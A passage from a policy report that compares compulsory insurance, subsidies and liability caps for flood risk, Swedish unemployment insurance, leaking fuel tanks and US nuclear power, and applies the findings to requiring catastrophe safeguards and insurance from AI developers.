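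She did find adverse selection based on an observable characteristic, whether a house had to meet the minimum height. Houses that had to meet it were about 25% less likely to have insurance at a given price and 31% cheaper to insure, and premiums did not fully reflect this. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), who also studied lower-risk areas, report strong evidence of adverse selection caused by the programme not using all the available information about flood risk. The two findings are compatible because an insurer that ignores public information can suffer adverse selection even if its customers have no private information.

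Wagner calculates that the expectation of government aid explains less than 15% of the gap between what uninsured homeowners would pay for flood insurance and what they could expect to receive from it. The average federal emergency grant was less than a tenth of the average flood insurance payout. Plans to abandon the house and the mortgage after a flood, a household version of the judgment-proof problem, are also unlikely to explain much, since more than three quarters of homeowners owned at least 20% of their home's value, roughly the size of an average claim. Paperwork doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Many people buy flood insurance soon after they buy a house, then let it lapse the following year, when renewing would take only a cheque or an online payment.

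That leaves misjudgment as a plausible explanation. In one survey that Wagner cites, about 40% of residents in high-risk zones were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade. That survey and others found that 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their risk. More people buy insurance after a flood, which they would have little reason to do if they had already understood the risk. Still, Ostriker and Russo say that both misperceived risk and expectations of government aid weaken flood precautions, and Collier et al. say the exact reason for such low demand is still unclear.

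Without Hurricane Katrina in 2005, average premiums and payouts would have been about equal, and Wagner calculates that ignoring Katrina could account for about 45% of the gap. Seventeen years of data are too few to show how often to expect such a storm. Premiums were two thirds of the expected cost if one comes every 17 years, and about 95% if one comes every 170. Homeowners who disregarded Katrina may have made the typical mistake about tail risk, or they may have been less wrong than they appear in the data. But the programme's price tables included explicit discounts for older houses, so the owners of those houses were subsidised however often such storms occur.

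### The value of a flood mandate

Wagner estimated the effects of two reforms, one that raised premiums to match expected payouts and one that enforced the duty to insure. Whether higher premiums would help depends on whether homeowners' choices reflect what insurance is worth to them. If they do, the increase would bring a gain of about $30 a year per high-risk homeowner, because the programme would stop insuring people who value the cover at less than it costs. If low demand is a mistake, the same increase would cause a loss of about $1,770 per homeowner, because 15% of them would drop insurance they would be better off keeping.

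Assuming that low demand is a mistake, Wagner finds that an enforced mandate could bring a gain as large as $3,500 to $8,000 a year per high-risk homeowner. These figures are uncertain because they depend on how much people would value relief from risk if they understood it, which she could not observe and had to infer from studies of other kinds of insurance. Her estimate is about $90 a year for each $1,000 of cover, on top of an expected payout of about $6. For $200,000 of cover, a well-informed homeowner would then be willing to pay about $19,000 a year for a policy that pays out about $1,200 on average, which seems implausibly high. The gain from the mandate is proportional to the $90 figure, so if the true value were a tenth of that, the gain would be too.

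The direction of the result is more certain than its size. If people who refuse insurance have misjudged the risk, and cover is worth at least a little more to them than its expected payout, insuring them does more good than harm. Wagner favours an enforced mandate with premiums that reflect the risk, because subsidised premiums encourage people to move to places that flood. If premiums rose without an enforced mandate, many people would cancel their insurance. She suggests targeted help for homeowners who cannot afford the full price.

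### Unemployment insurance in Sweden

Sweden requires workers to have basic unemployment insurance, which is funded by a payroll tax and typically replaces about a fifth of earnings. Workers who pay an additional premium get 80% of their previous earnings instead, up to a cap. The government sets this premium and heavily subsidises the extra cover. In most countries workers get a single level of cover, so Sweden offers an unusual chance to see who wants more.

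Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2021) studied that choice in *Risk-Based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* and found that workers who bought supplementary cover were more than twice as likely to be unemployed as those who did not. This looks like the standard argument for a universal mandate. If the riskiest workers buy the most insurance, an insurer that covers its own costs must charge a high premium, which drives safer workers away and pushes the premium up again. A mandate prevents this by keeping everyone insured.

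However, higher unemployment among the insured could be because riskier workers buy more cover (adverse selection) or because generous cover leads people to stay out of work longer (moral hazard). A mandate deals with adverse selection but spreads moral hazard to everyone.

To separate the causes, the researchers used the government's sudden decision in 2007 to more than quadruple the premium. About 10% of workers gave up the supplementary cover. This divided workers into three groups: those who kept it at the higher price, those who bought it only at the lower price, and those who did not want it even at the lower price. The researchers predicted how many days each group would spend unemployed under basic and under supplementary cover. They could then compare what workers would pay for the supplementary cover with what it would cost to provide.

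*Choice in Insurance Markets*, a 2021 review by Hendren, Landais and Spinnewijn, two of whom worked on the Swedish study, concludes from these estimates that about 85% of workers valued the extra cover at more than it cost. Forcing the other 15% to take it would have cost more than it was worth to them, partly because their moral hazard was large. Adverse selection was real but small compared with moral hazard and with the differences in how much workers valued the insurance.

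The subsidy addresses the adverse selection that remains. An efficient price would equal the cost of the extra cover for workers who are unsure whether to buy it. A fund that has to break even must instead charge them the cost of covering its average member, which is higher because that member is riskier. When Sweden added a charge in 2008 that varied with the riskiness of each unemployment fund, members began to leave the riskier funds, and the government returned to equal premiums in 2014. Hendren and colleagues place the efficient price between the levels before and after the 2007 increase, which would still require a large subsidy.

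A single mandate at some level between basic and supplementary cover might still be better than letting workers choose. The study tested this by examining whether the two levels should be closer together, and found that the gap was probably about right, which suggests that no intermediate level for everyone would do better. The calculation treats a krona as worth the same to every worker, so a government that wanted to help high-risk workers more could still prefer a mandate.

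### When choice is worth having

The review offers a general rule that can account for both verdicts. Suppose that everyone already has the best single level of cover and the government offers a little more to anyone who wants to buy it. The gain per buyer is

value of choice = W − R − E − M

Each letter is a difference between the average buyer and the average member of the population: W in what they would pay for the extra cover, R in its expected payout, E in how much they overestimate its worth, and M in the cost of the moral hazard it causes. Choice is valuable if people who want more insurance benefit more from it, but less so if they want it only because they are riskier, mistaken about its worth, or more likely to change their behaviour once insured.

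In this invented example, half of all workers buy the extra cover, and the other half underestimate their risk by whatever amount buyers overestimate theirs.

| Yearly amount per worker | Average worker | Buyers, if nobody makes mistakes | Buyers, if they overestimate the cover's worth by $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $700 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| True value | $700 | $1,100 | $700 |
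| Expected payout | $500 | $600 | $600 |
| Cost of moral hazard | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Net gain from the cover | $0 | $300 | −$100 |

Buyers behave identically in the last two columns, but letting workers choose creates $300 of value per buyer in one case and destroys $100 per buyer in the other. In the second case, the workers who stay out would gain from cover on average. It is truly worth $700 to them and costs $600, but they would pay only $300 for it.

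Price data alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Swedish workers barely reacted when their premium quadrupled, and American homeowners reacted weakly to much smaller increases. The Swedish study treats the weak response as a sign that workers differ greatly in how much they value insurance, while Wagner attributes low demand for flood cover largely to error. Both readings are partly assumptions. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that inertia could explain the Swedish response, and that the conclusion in favour of choice holds only if mistakes are unimportant. They also cite evidence that workers' choices vary with their intelligence test scores and respond more to risks that are easy to notice.

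There is still good reason to interpret the two cases differently. A worker can sensibly value unemployment insurance at less than it costs the insurer, partly because insured workers stay out of work longer, and each extra week without a job is worth much less to them than the insurer pays for it. Flood insurance does not make floods more likely. Wagner calculates that even if insurance had led every insured homeowner not to raise their house, moral hazard would explain at most a quarter of the gap between what homeowners will pay and their expected payouts. It is therefore harder to argue that a homeowner who won't pay the expected payout knows what the cover is worth.

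### The paternalism objection

Even if homeowners are wrong about the odds, one can object to the government overruling them about their own houses. Suppose a homeowner believes the yearly chance of a flood is 0.2% when it is really 1%, and a flood would do $100,000 of damage. A fair premium is $1,000 a year, but she expects the policy to pay back only $200 a year on average, so she thinks a mandate would cost her $800 a year. She also has about a three-in-four chance of going 30 years without a flood, so she may never find out that she was wrong.

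In *Overconfidence, Insurance, and Paternalism*, Alvaro Sandroni and Francesco Squintani (2007) showed that overconfidence can undermine the usual argument for compulsory insurance. In the standard model, insurers cannot tell safe customers from risky ones, so they offer safe customers only limited cover at a low price, so that risky customers will prefer a more generous policy. A compulsory layer of insurance can then benefit everyone, because safe customers pay more than their share for it but can buy more cover on top.

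Overconfident customers are risky but believe they are safe, so they buy the same limited policy as safe customers and drive up its price. If there are enough of them, safe customers no longer want much more cover at that price, and the compulsory layer only makes them worse off. Overconfident customers hold the same beliefs as safe ones, so judged by those beliefs it harms them too. Given their actual risk, however, they may gain, because they pay less for the compulsory layer than it costs to insure them.

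A government can respect people's beliefs about their own lives and still try to correct them, such as by publishing better flood maps. Wagner notes that policies aimed directly at the mistake could also work in principle, but that the government would need to know more about the mistake. A mandate works whether homeowners underestimate the risk, ignore it or put off the decision, so the government doesn't need to know which they are doing. But because it applies regardless of people's reasons, it also overrides those who had good reasons to refuse.

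### Applying the rule to AI developers

The paternalism objection has little force for AI developers, because most of the loss they risk would fall on other people. In the worked example, the developer gets only $50m of the safeguard's $500m yearly benefit, and other people get the remaining $450m. Even if the government valued the developer's share at the $10m the developer thinks it is worth, the total benefit would be $460m, still more than twice the cost.

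A developer's opinion of a safeguard may still be useful evidence. Wagner could conclude that homeowners undervalued insurance because she had 17 years of claims to compare with their choices, and even then one hurricane made a large difference. A regulator has no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so it is harder to rule out that a developer refuses a safeguard because it knows the safeguard does not work. Wagner also found that homeowners seemed to have no private knowledge of their flood risk, which strengthens the case for a flood mandate. AI developers may have such knowledge, since they know their own systems much better than a regulator does, although the break-ins of 2026 show that they can also miss what their models are doing.

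The subsidy did better than the mandate in the two-firm example because developers' choices are most informative about what a precaution will cost them. That advantage disappears if enough low-cost developers never consider the subsidy. Each of these inattentive developers costs society $300m a year in lost benefits, while a mandate wastes only $100m on each high-cost developer. Ignoring the cost of raising taxes, the mandate is better once there is more than one inattentive low-cost developer for every three high-cost ones.

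A mandate can allow for different costs too. Raising a house above flood level costs about $5,000 during construction but between $15,000 and $150,000 afterwards, according to figures Wagner cites. In a shallow flood a raised house costs the insurer about $3,000 less, so raising it during construction pays for itself after two such floods, while raising it later takes five to fifty. The flood programme requires the extra height only for new houses. An AI law could require a safeguard in new systems and subsidise adding it to older ones, or exempt any developer that can show its costs exceed the benefit. To grant exemptions, the regulator would have to check a company's costs, which is easier than checking its beliefs about a disaster that has never happened, though every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

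A mandate has to be enforced, whether or not it is flexible. The American rule shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance, and the homeowners who let their policies lapse after a year show that a single check is not enough. A developer could likewise install a safeguard to get a licence and stop using it once the inspectors had left.

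## Underground fuel tanks: subsidised funds against risk-priced insurance

When a petrol station's underground tank leaks, the fuel can reach the groundwater and ruin other people's wells. Much of the harm falls on strangers, as it would in an AI catastrophe, but leaks are common enough that researchers can measure their rate. The United States requires tank owners to show that they can pay for leaks, and states have differed in how they let owners show this. After Michigan replaced a cheap public fund with private insurance in 1995, its leak rate fell further than the rates in two neighbouring states that kept their funds.

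### The duty to have cover

In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate the tanks, and the agency issued its rules in 1988. Under the *Financial Responsibility* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a petrol station's owner must be able to pay at least $1m per leak for cleaning up and compensating others. The owner must also be able to pay at least $1m in total for each year's leaks, or $2m if it has more than 100 tanks. An owner can meet these requirements without insurance if its tangible net worth is at least $10m and at least ten times the required yearly total.

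Few small stations could afford to clean up a large leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) point out in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that the cleanup can easily cost more than a station's future profits are worth. The requirement to have cover is meant to solve this judgment-proof problem.

In the 1980s, private insurance was expensive and hard to find, and station owners protested that many stations would have to close. Many states responded by creating public funds that met the federal requirement for them. More than 30 states had such a fund in 2011. Owners typically paid $100 per tank a year, and a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one, and it did not rise after a leak.

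The subsidy was large. In the early 1990s, about nine in every 100 active sites in Michigan reported a leak each year. Cleaning up a leak typically cost at least $60,000 at the time, so the expected cost per site was over $5,000 a year, whereas a station with three tanks would typically have paid $300.

The funds also required owners to follow federal technical standards, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states did not always withhold money from violators. Owners and legislators saw clean-up payments as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground.

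### Michigan's switch to private insurance

By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from 1 July 1995 owners had to find private insurance. Indiana had set its tax high enough from the start and made no major changes.

Private insurers based premiums on a tank's design, age and leak history. In 2004 one large insurer's basic rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. At those rates, a double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year sooner saved about $3,300 in premiums, and the researchers estimated that doing the work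 early cost about $2,700. Even an owner who was certain that the old tanks would never leak would have saved the $3,300.

Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. They left 1995 out of the averages because the switch came halfway through that year.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
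|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

The rates include closed sites, which rarely report leaks. Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion or close them. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years and about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 3,200 fewer leaks, which saved about $400m at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. This figure excludes any harm to health and what owners spent replacing tanks sooner.

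The estimate assumes that without the switch Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. Since Michigan started with a higher rate, one could equally assume that its rate would have fallen by the same percentage. It would then have been about 3.5 instead of 2.6, and the switch would have prevented about 2,000 leaks, saving about $250m.

### How owners reduced leaks

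The researchers had no records of the equipment each owner bought, so they inferred it from the tanks in use. At stations that stayed open throughout, the leak rate fell by 57% in Michigan and 41% in Illinois. The Michigan stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the Illinois stations kept about the same number. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

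Stations that stayed open account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and sites that closed account for the rest. Owners in the two states closed about the same share of sites, but the sites closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks. The improvement from closures is harder to attribute to insurance, because those Michigan sites were already leaking 1.7 times as often as their Illinois counterparts before the switch. Still, the timing suggests that insurance played a part. Michigan's owners closed sites steadily between 1995 and 1999, whereas the number of active sites in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline.

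### Other possible explanations

Michigan was the only state in the comparison that switched, so anything else that happened there at the time could have affected the result. Among stations that stayed open, Michigan's had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois. The federal deadline might therefore have reduced leaks more in Michigan than in Illinois even if Michigan's fund had continued.

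Owners may also have hurried to report leaks while the fund would still pay. According to *The Report* (2013) by Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, the fund's administrator warned owners in 1992 that the fund would stop accepting claims after 90 days, but the state then extended the fuel charge and the fund stayed open. A rush would have raised the number of reported leaks before 1995 and lowered it afterwards without preventing any leaks. Yin and colleagues do not discuss the warning. By a rough calculation, the whole gap between Michigan and Illinois would disappear if about 1,200 of the leaks reported in Michigan from 1990 to 1994, or one in seven, would otherwise have been reported after 1995. A rush explains the later years less convincingly, since Michigan's rate was below Illinois's in most years up to 2003.

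Michigan also rewrote its liability law and clean-up standards in 1995 and 1996. Owners had been liable regardless of fault, but the new law based liability on who had caused the pollution. It is hard to say how these changes affected the number of reported leaks.

Another possibility is that owners with private insurance hid more leaks. The researchers doubt this, because the fine for not reporting is $11,000 a day, states require an inspection when an owner removes a tank, and buyers usually test the soil. They also argue that reporting an insured leak costs the owner little. But private insurance often excludes old leaks. EPA (2011) examined 25 private policies and found one that covered tanks installed in 1988 only for leaks that began after March 2004. An owner who discovers an older leak under such a policy must pay for the whole clean-up, and so has a reason not to report it. A public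 fund would remove that reason.

Nine more states, including Texas and Florida, had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for similar studies there. If leaks fell after each closure, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to Michigan's old tanks or new laws.

### What the comparison tests

Owners in all three states were legally required to have cover throughout the period, so the study cannot show whether this mandate is better than no mandate. It shows what happened when owners had to switch from paying a flat, subsidised fee to buying cover priced on their own risk. The subsidised fund had weakened the mandate, because it let owners comply without giving them any more reason to prevent leaks.

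Besides pricing by risk, insurers could refuse to cover a tank. In 1997, one of three insurers would not cover a typical bare steel system from 1975. Twenty-two of the policies that EPA examined excluded losses caused by breaking environmental law. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists refusing cover and rejecting claims alongside risk-based premiums as ways for insurers to limit moral hazard. The Michigan result reflects all of these measures together. A public fund could copy some of them, for example by charging more for older tanks, but the researchers knew of no fund that even raised its fee after a leak.

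A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), argues for compulsory insurance by comparing it with fines and with rules that prescribe safe practices. Fines after a leak do little to deter firms that cannot pay them, and firms ignore safety rules because regulators cannot monitor every firm. Regulators can check that a station has insurance much more easily than they can check that it maintains its tanks properly, and the paper concludes that insurance reduced leaks. But compulsory insurance leaves the insurer to check the tanks, so it helps only if the insurer does so or charges for the risk.

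Strict insurers may also leave more pollution costs unpaid. EPA described a 2009 survey of 556 Michigan tank owners, of whom 62 replied and 20 had made claims. Insurers paid ten in full, partly refused three and refused seven. These proportions may be misleading because so few owners replied. Insurers told EPA that they rarely refused a claim outright, but gave it no data.

Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board concluded that private insurance was "not the best method" of protecting the public and recommended a new public fund. Six of its nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which stood to benefit from the fund. The case for a public fund is stronger for old leaks than for new ones, which Boyd and Kunreuther treat separately in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*. A premium cannot prevent a leak that has already happened, so a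 public fund can pay for old pollution without making owners less careful, as long as they do not expect it to pay for future leaks too.

### Subsidising cover or subsidising precautions

The state funds made insurance cheap for all owners, whatever they did about leaks. A state could instead have paid for a particular precaution, such as a double-walled tank. A $3,000 grant would have covered the extra cost, and an inspector could have checked the tank before it was buried. But a grant would not have made owners close sites that leaked too much to be worth running, and closures accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement.

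Michigan later subsidised a specific action, but it was cleaning up leaks rather than preventing them. A temporary programme created in 2004 matched owners' spending at sites where work had begun before the old fund closed. It paid about $29.6m at 554 sites. The advisory board credits the programme with more completed clean-ups, but does not compare these sites with similar ones that received nothing.

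The same choice would arise if a government made AI developers buy insurance and wanted to help them afford it. The table shows three forms of help in the worked example, where the safeguard costs $200m a year. With no help, the developer pays a fair premium for full cover.

| Form of help | Developer's premium without the safeguard | Developer's premium with it | Saving from installing it |
|---|---|---|---|
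| None | $1bn | $500m | $500m |
| Public fund with a flat fee of $100m | $100m | $100m | none |
| Government pays 90% of the premium | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Government pays a fixed $450m towards the premium | $550m | $50m | $500m |

The developer would decline the safeguard under either the flat fee or the 90% subsidy. The fixed payment costs taxpayers the same as covering 90% of the lower premium, but it preserves the full incentive because the developer receives the same sum whether or not it adopts the safeguard. A flat-fee fund could also work if the government separately paid the $200m for the safeguard.

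Even the fixed payment encourages too much risky activity. The developer would pay $50m for insurance and $200m for the safeguard, so it would go ahead with a project earning $250m a year, although the project would be worthwhile for society only if it earned at least $700m.

### Why insurers could price the risk

Insurers could charge tank owners according to risk because there are many similar tanks, their age and construction are easy to check, and they leak often. Yin and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,300 new leaks a year nationwide. An insurer covering 1,000 active sites in Michigan in the early 1990s could have expected about 90 leaks a year, enough to learn within a few years how much worse old steel tanks were than new ones.

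An insurer of AI catastrophes would have to set premiums with almost no claims to learn from, as insurers of nuclear power stations have had to do.

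## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance with capped liability

American nuclear power stations have had to carry liability insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The same law limits what the industry must pay after an accident, so it is both a mandate and a subsidy. The United States has had only one major reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, so researchers can't compare accident rates under different rules the way they did with leaking fuel tanks.

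### Who pays after an accident

A reactor's owner is liable for all the harm its radiation does to the public, and after a severe release the owner must give up most of its legal defences. Victims then have to prove only that the radiation caused them a loss and how large the loss was, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

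The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025.

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | The private insurers of the site where the accident happened |
| Next $15bn | All operators, up to $158m for each reactor |
| Next $750m | All operators, up to a further $7.9m for each reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | The victims, unless Congress provides the money |

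For the first layer of cover, every site must carry $500m of private insurance, the most that insurers will offer. The premium for a site with one reactor averages $1.1m a year. Operators pay for the shared layer only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit on these payments at $24.7m per reactor a year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount. If damages exceed the liability cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not specify a source of funding.

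In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, allowing new reactors to join until the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could reconsider the rules as old plants closed and new designs appeared. Reactors already in the scheme stay in it for as long as they operate.

The government's role was originally larger. In 1957 private insurers offered $60m of cover and the government promised another $500m, for an original liability cap of $560m. Congress created the shared layer in 1975. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the industry could cover the whole $560m itself. The federal guarantee for large reactors then ended, and the cap has since risen with the industry's cover.

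The guarantee still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts. Their operators carry at most $74m of insurance and do not contribute to the shared layer, and the government pays any further damages up to $560m. Several planned reactors are this small, including an 80-megawatt design by X-energy and a 75-megawatt one by Oklo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The public therefore bears more of the risk for new designs, which insurers know least about.

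### What the cap is worth

The mandate requires operators to buy private cover and to promise up to $166m per reactor towards other operators' accidents. The subsidy is the premium they save by not needing cover above the cap. It costs the Treasury nothing unless there is a disaster and Congress steps in. The payments in the worked example reward particular safeguards, but an operator receives this subsidy for running a reactor, so it encourages more of the risky activity.

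The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, estimates the subsidy from capped liability at about $600,000 per reactor a year. The office took the odds of fatal accidents from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia. It estimated the harm using an Energy Department model of a release near Philadelphia, valuing each death at $5m and each injury at $2.5m and adding property damage. It concluded that a $500bn accident would happen three times in 100 million years.

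Multiplying those two figures gives $15,000 a year, a fortieth of the published estimate. A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, so the office may have added up the losses over a plant's lifetime, but the chapter does not explain the difference. The office warned that its estimate was not precise. It calculated that even a subsidy ten times as large would equal only about 1% of the cost of generating electricity at a new plant.

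A different estimate starts from the chance of damage to a reactor's core, which Arceneaux and colleagues put at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 operating reactors, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year. They also collected operators' projections of the worst accidents. The costliest would do $56.8bn of economic damage outside the plant, which is $40.5bn above the cap. If every core accident were that bad, the cap would be worth about $2.2m per reactor a year.

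Insurers charge $1.1m a year for $500m of cover. At that rate, an extra $40.5bn would cost $89m a year. This far overstates the expected loss, because the first $500m of cover pays for many small claims that would never reach the cap.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance per reactor | Loss above the cap | Yearly value of the cap per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, as published | 3 in 100 million | $490bn | $600,000 |
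| The same odds and loss, multiplied | 3 in 100 million | $490bn | $15,000 |
| Every core accident costs $56.8bn | 1 in 19,000 | $40.5bn | $2.2m |
| Every core accident costs $200bn | 1 in 19,000 | $184bn | $9.8m |
| Today's premium rate, applied to higher cover | Not used | $40.5bn | $89m |

The $200bn in the fourth row is roughly Arceneaux and colleagues' figure for the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The row assumes that every damaged core leads to a disaster on that scale, but at Three Mile Island the core partly melted and insurers paid only $71m. If one core accident in a hundred were as bad as Fukushima, the $9.8m would fall to $98,000.

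The operating record is too short to show which figure is right. Since 1996 American reactors have operated for roughly 3,000 reactor-years without an accident that exceeded the private cover. At 95% confidence, this rules out only accident rates above about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimated rate is more than 30,000 times lower. The estimate also leaves out accidents that kill nobody, on the grounds that the industry's cover might already pay for them, although evacuations and contaminated land can be very expensive too.

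### Whether the cover would have existed anyway

Supporters of the Act say it created private cover that victims could not otherwise have relied on. Before nuclear power, insurers had never offered any American industry more than $15m of cover. Utilities and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the nuclear business without a limit on liability. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the American scheme made more non-governmental money available than the next ten countries' schemes combined, while China required only $48m.

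However, the companies that gave this testimony stood to gain from the cap. Insurers had formed their pool in 1956 and issued their first nuclear policy in June 1957, three months before the Act became law. They may have expected Congress to act, but they offered the $60m before it did. Private cover also hasn't grown in real terms since then. The $60m offered in 1957 was worth $546m in 2019 dollars, more than the $450m that insurers provided in 2019.

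The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that operators can buy far more insurance for damage to their own plants and lost business than the industry's stated maximum for harm to others. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of insurance for cleaning up a site after an accident, about twice the private insurance for harm to the public.

Private insurance now provides only about 3% of the $16.3bn. The rest is a shared layer that the operators have promised to pay. This layer is therefore the Act's largest contribution to victims, and no single operator could have arranged it. Without the Act, there might have been less money for victims, but also fewer reactors and less risk.

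### Does the cap make operators less careful?

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say the cap protects operators from the full cost of the worst accidents. If three reactors at one American site failed together, as at Fukushima, the cap would be $47.8bn. The service cites media reports that put Fukushima's damages at more than $90bn, about twice the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure more than four times the cap.

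The way operators split the cost of an accident may weaken their safety incentives more than the cap does. The operator that causes an accident pays the same amount per reactor into the shared layer as every other operator. If a company with one reactor cut the yearly chance of a $56.8bn accident by 1 in 10,000, the benefit to society would be worth $5.68m a year. The company would save about $17,000 a year in expected contributions, while the other operators would together save about $1.6m. Doubling the shared layer would raise the company's saving only to about $33,000.

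Without the Price-Anderson Act, a company with $10bn in assets could lose all of them, and the same precaution would save it $1m a year. The Act therefore raises the amount that victims can collect from $10bn to $16.3bn, but lowers the company's own contribution from $10bn to $166m. The Act would reduce care less at a reactor owned by a subsidiary with few other assets, because the subsidiary would have less to lose even without the Act.

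Trout (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, and argues that a cap need not make firms careless. Bankruptcy already limits what they can lose, so a cap above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, can improve on ordinary liability. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200bn would make firms more careful, and expects it to reduce the amount of risky activity instead.

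His argument about bankruptcy works if the insurance makes careless firms pay more. The private layer can do this, but the shared layer charges every reactor the same amount, like the flat-fee funds for fuel tanks.

The risk of destroying the reactor gives operators a stronger reason to avoid accidents than liability to the public does. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took 12 years and cost about $973m, nearly 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. This part of the loss is a self-regarding risk, and the cap on liability to the public does not reduce it.

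### Inspections and premiums

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States. Arceneaux and colleagues describe how ANI sets premiums, in a chapter based largely on ANI's own material. Serious accidents have been too rare for ANI to calculate the odds from past claims, so it relies on its underwriters' judgement. It insures the industry as a whole over many years, using future premiums to pay for some past losses. This makes the insurance more stable but weakens the link between a plant's safety and its owner's premiums.

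ANI's engineers regularly inspect individual plants and give the owners reports and recommendations, according to Trout, who draws on a study of nuclear insurance by J. E. Gudgel. Insurers also model how an accident might develop, which partly makes up for the lack of claims data.

The financial reward for a good inspection is limited. Even if ANI halved the average premium for a one-reactor site, the owner would save only $550,000 a year. That might pay for better training or maintenance but not for a major change to a reactor. The owner would have more to fear from ANI refusing cover, because it would then have to find another way to show that it could pay $500m.

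### Three Mile Island and the industry's response

The accident on 28 March 1979 happened more than 20 years after ANI insured its first reactor operator. The insurance worked well as compensation. Insurers had $140m available and quickly advanced living expenses to people who left the area, some of whom later returned unspent money. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

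The insurance failed to prevent the accident at this plant, although we can't tell from one accident how many others the inspections had prevented. Afterwards, insurers raised the available cover to $160m, and their prices rose only modestly.

The accident also led the NRC to require insurance for cleaning up the plant itself, because it feared that owners would not be able to pay. The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. NEIL also reinsures part of ANI's business. In 2019 it took on 27% of the exposure under each liability policy, so operators collectively bore over a quarter of their own insured liability.

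Trout reports that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. This gives INPO considerable power, because NEIL is the only company that sells the on-site insurance the NRC requires. An operator expelled from INPO could lose the cover it needs to keep its licence. Trout also cites Joseph Rees's history of INPO, which describes a case where a utility's managers ignored warnings and INPO took those warnings to the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

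Operators have a reason to support such policing because the shared layer makes each of them help pay for the others' accidents. But Trout also attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. INPO could threaten managers partly because it could go to the NRC, which licenses their plants. Insurance and licensing reinforced each other, and we cannot tell from the available evidence how much INPO would have achieved with only one.

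### The safety record

The record since 1979 is better, but it contains very few events. ANI's first policy for a reactor operator dates from 1958, so Three Mile Island was one major accident in about 21 years. No American accident on that scale has happened in the 47 years since. If the underlying rate had stayed at one every 21 years, the chance of such a long gap would be about 10%. The fleet was also larger for most of the later period, which makes a real improvement more likely. However, this comparison overstates the evidence for improvement because it uses the accident as the dividing line.

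Claims are more common but less informative about catastrophes. From 1957 to 2018, ANI received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522m in losses and expenses, including the $71m for Three Mile Island. Some of these claims did not involve reactors covered by the Act, and we cannot tell from the total whether the plants became safer over time.

Even if the improvement is real, it is hard to attribute to insurance. INPO, NEIL and stricter federal oversight all followed the same accident and applied across the industry, so no similar American plants went without them to serve as a comparison. The NRC also imposed new safety measures after the 2001 terrorist attacks and the Fukushima disaster, and modelled core-damage risks reflect all of these changes together.

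The number of operating reactors also fell, from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. Between 2013 and 2022 operators permanently closed 13 reactors, three of them because they needed expensive repairs. Closing plants in poor condition can improve the industry's average safety even if the remaining operators take no more care than before.

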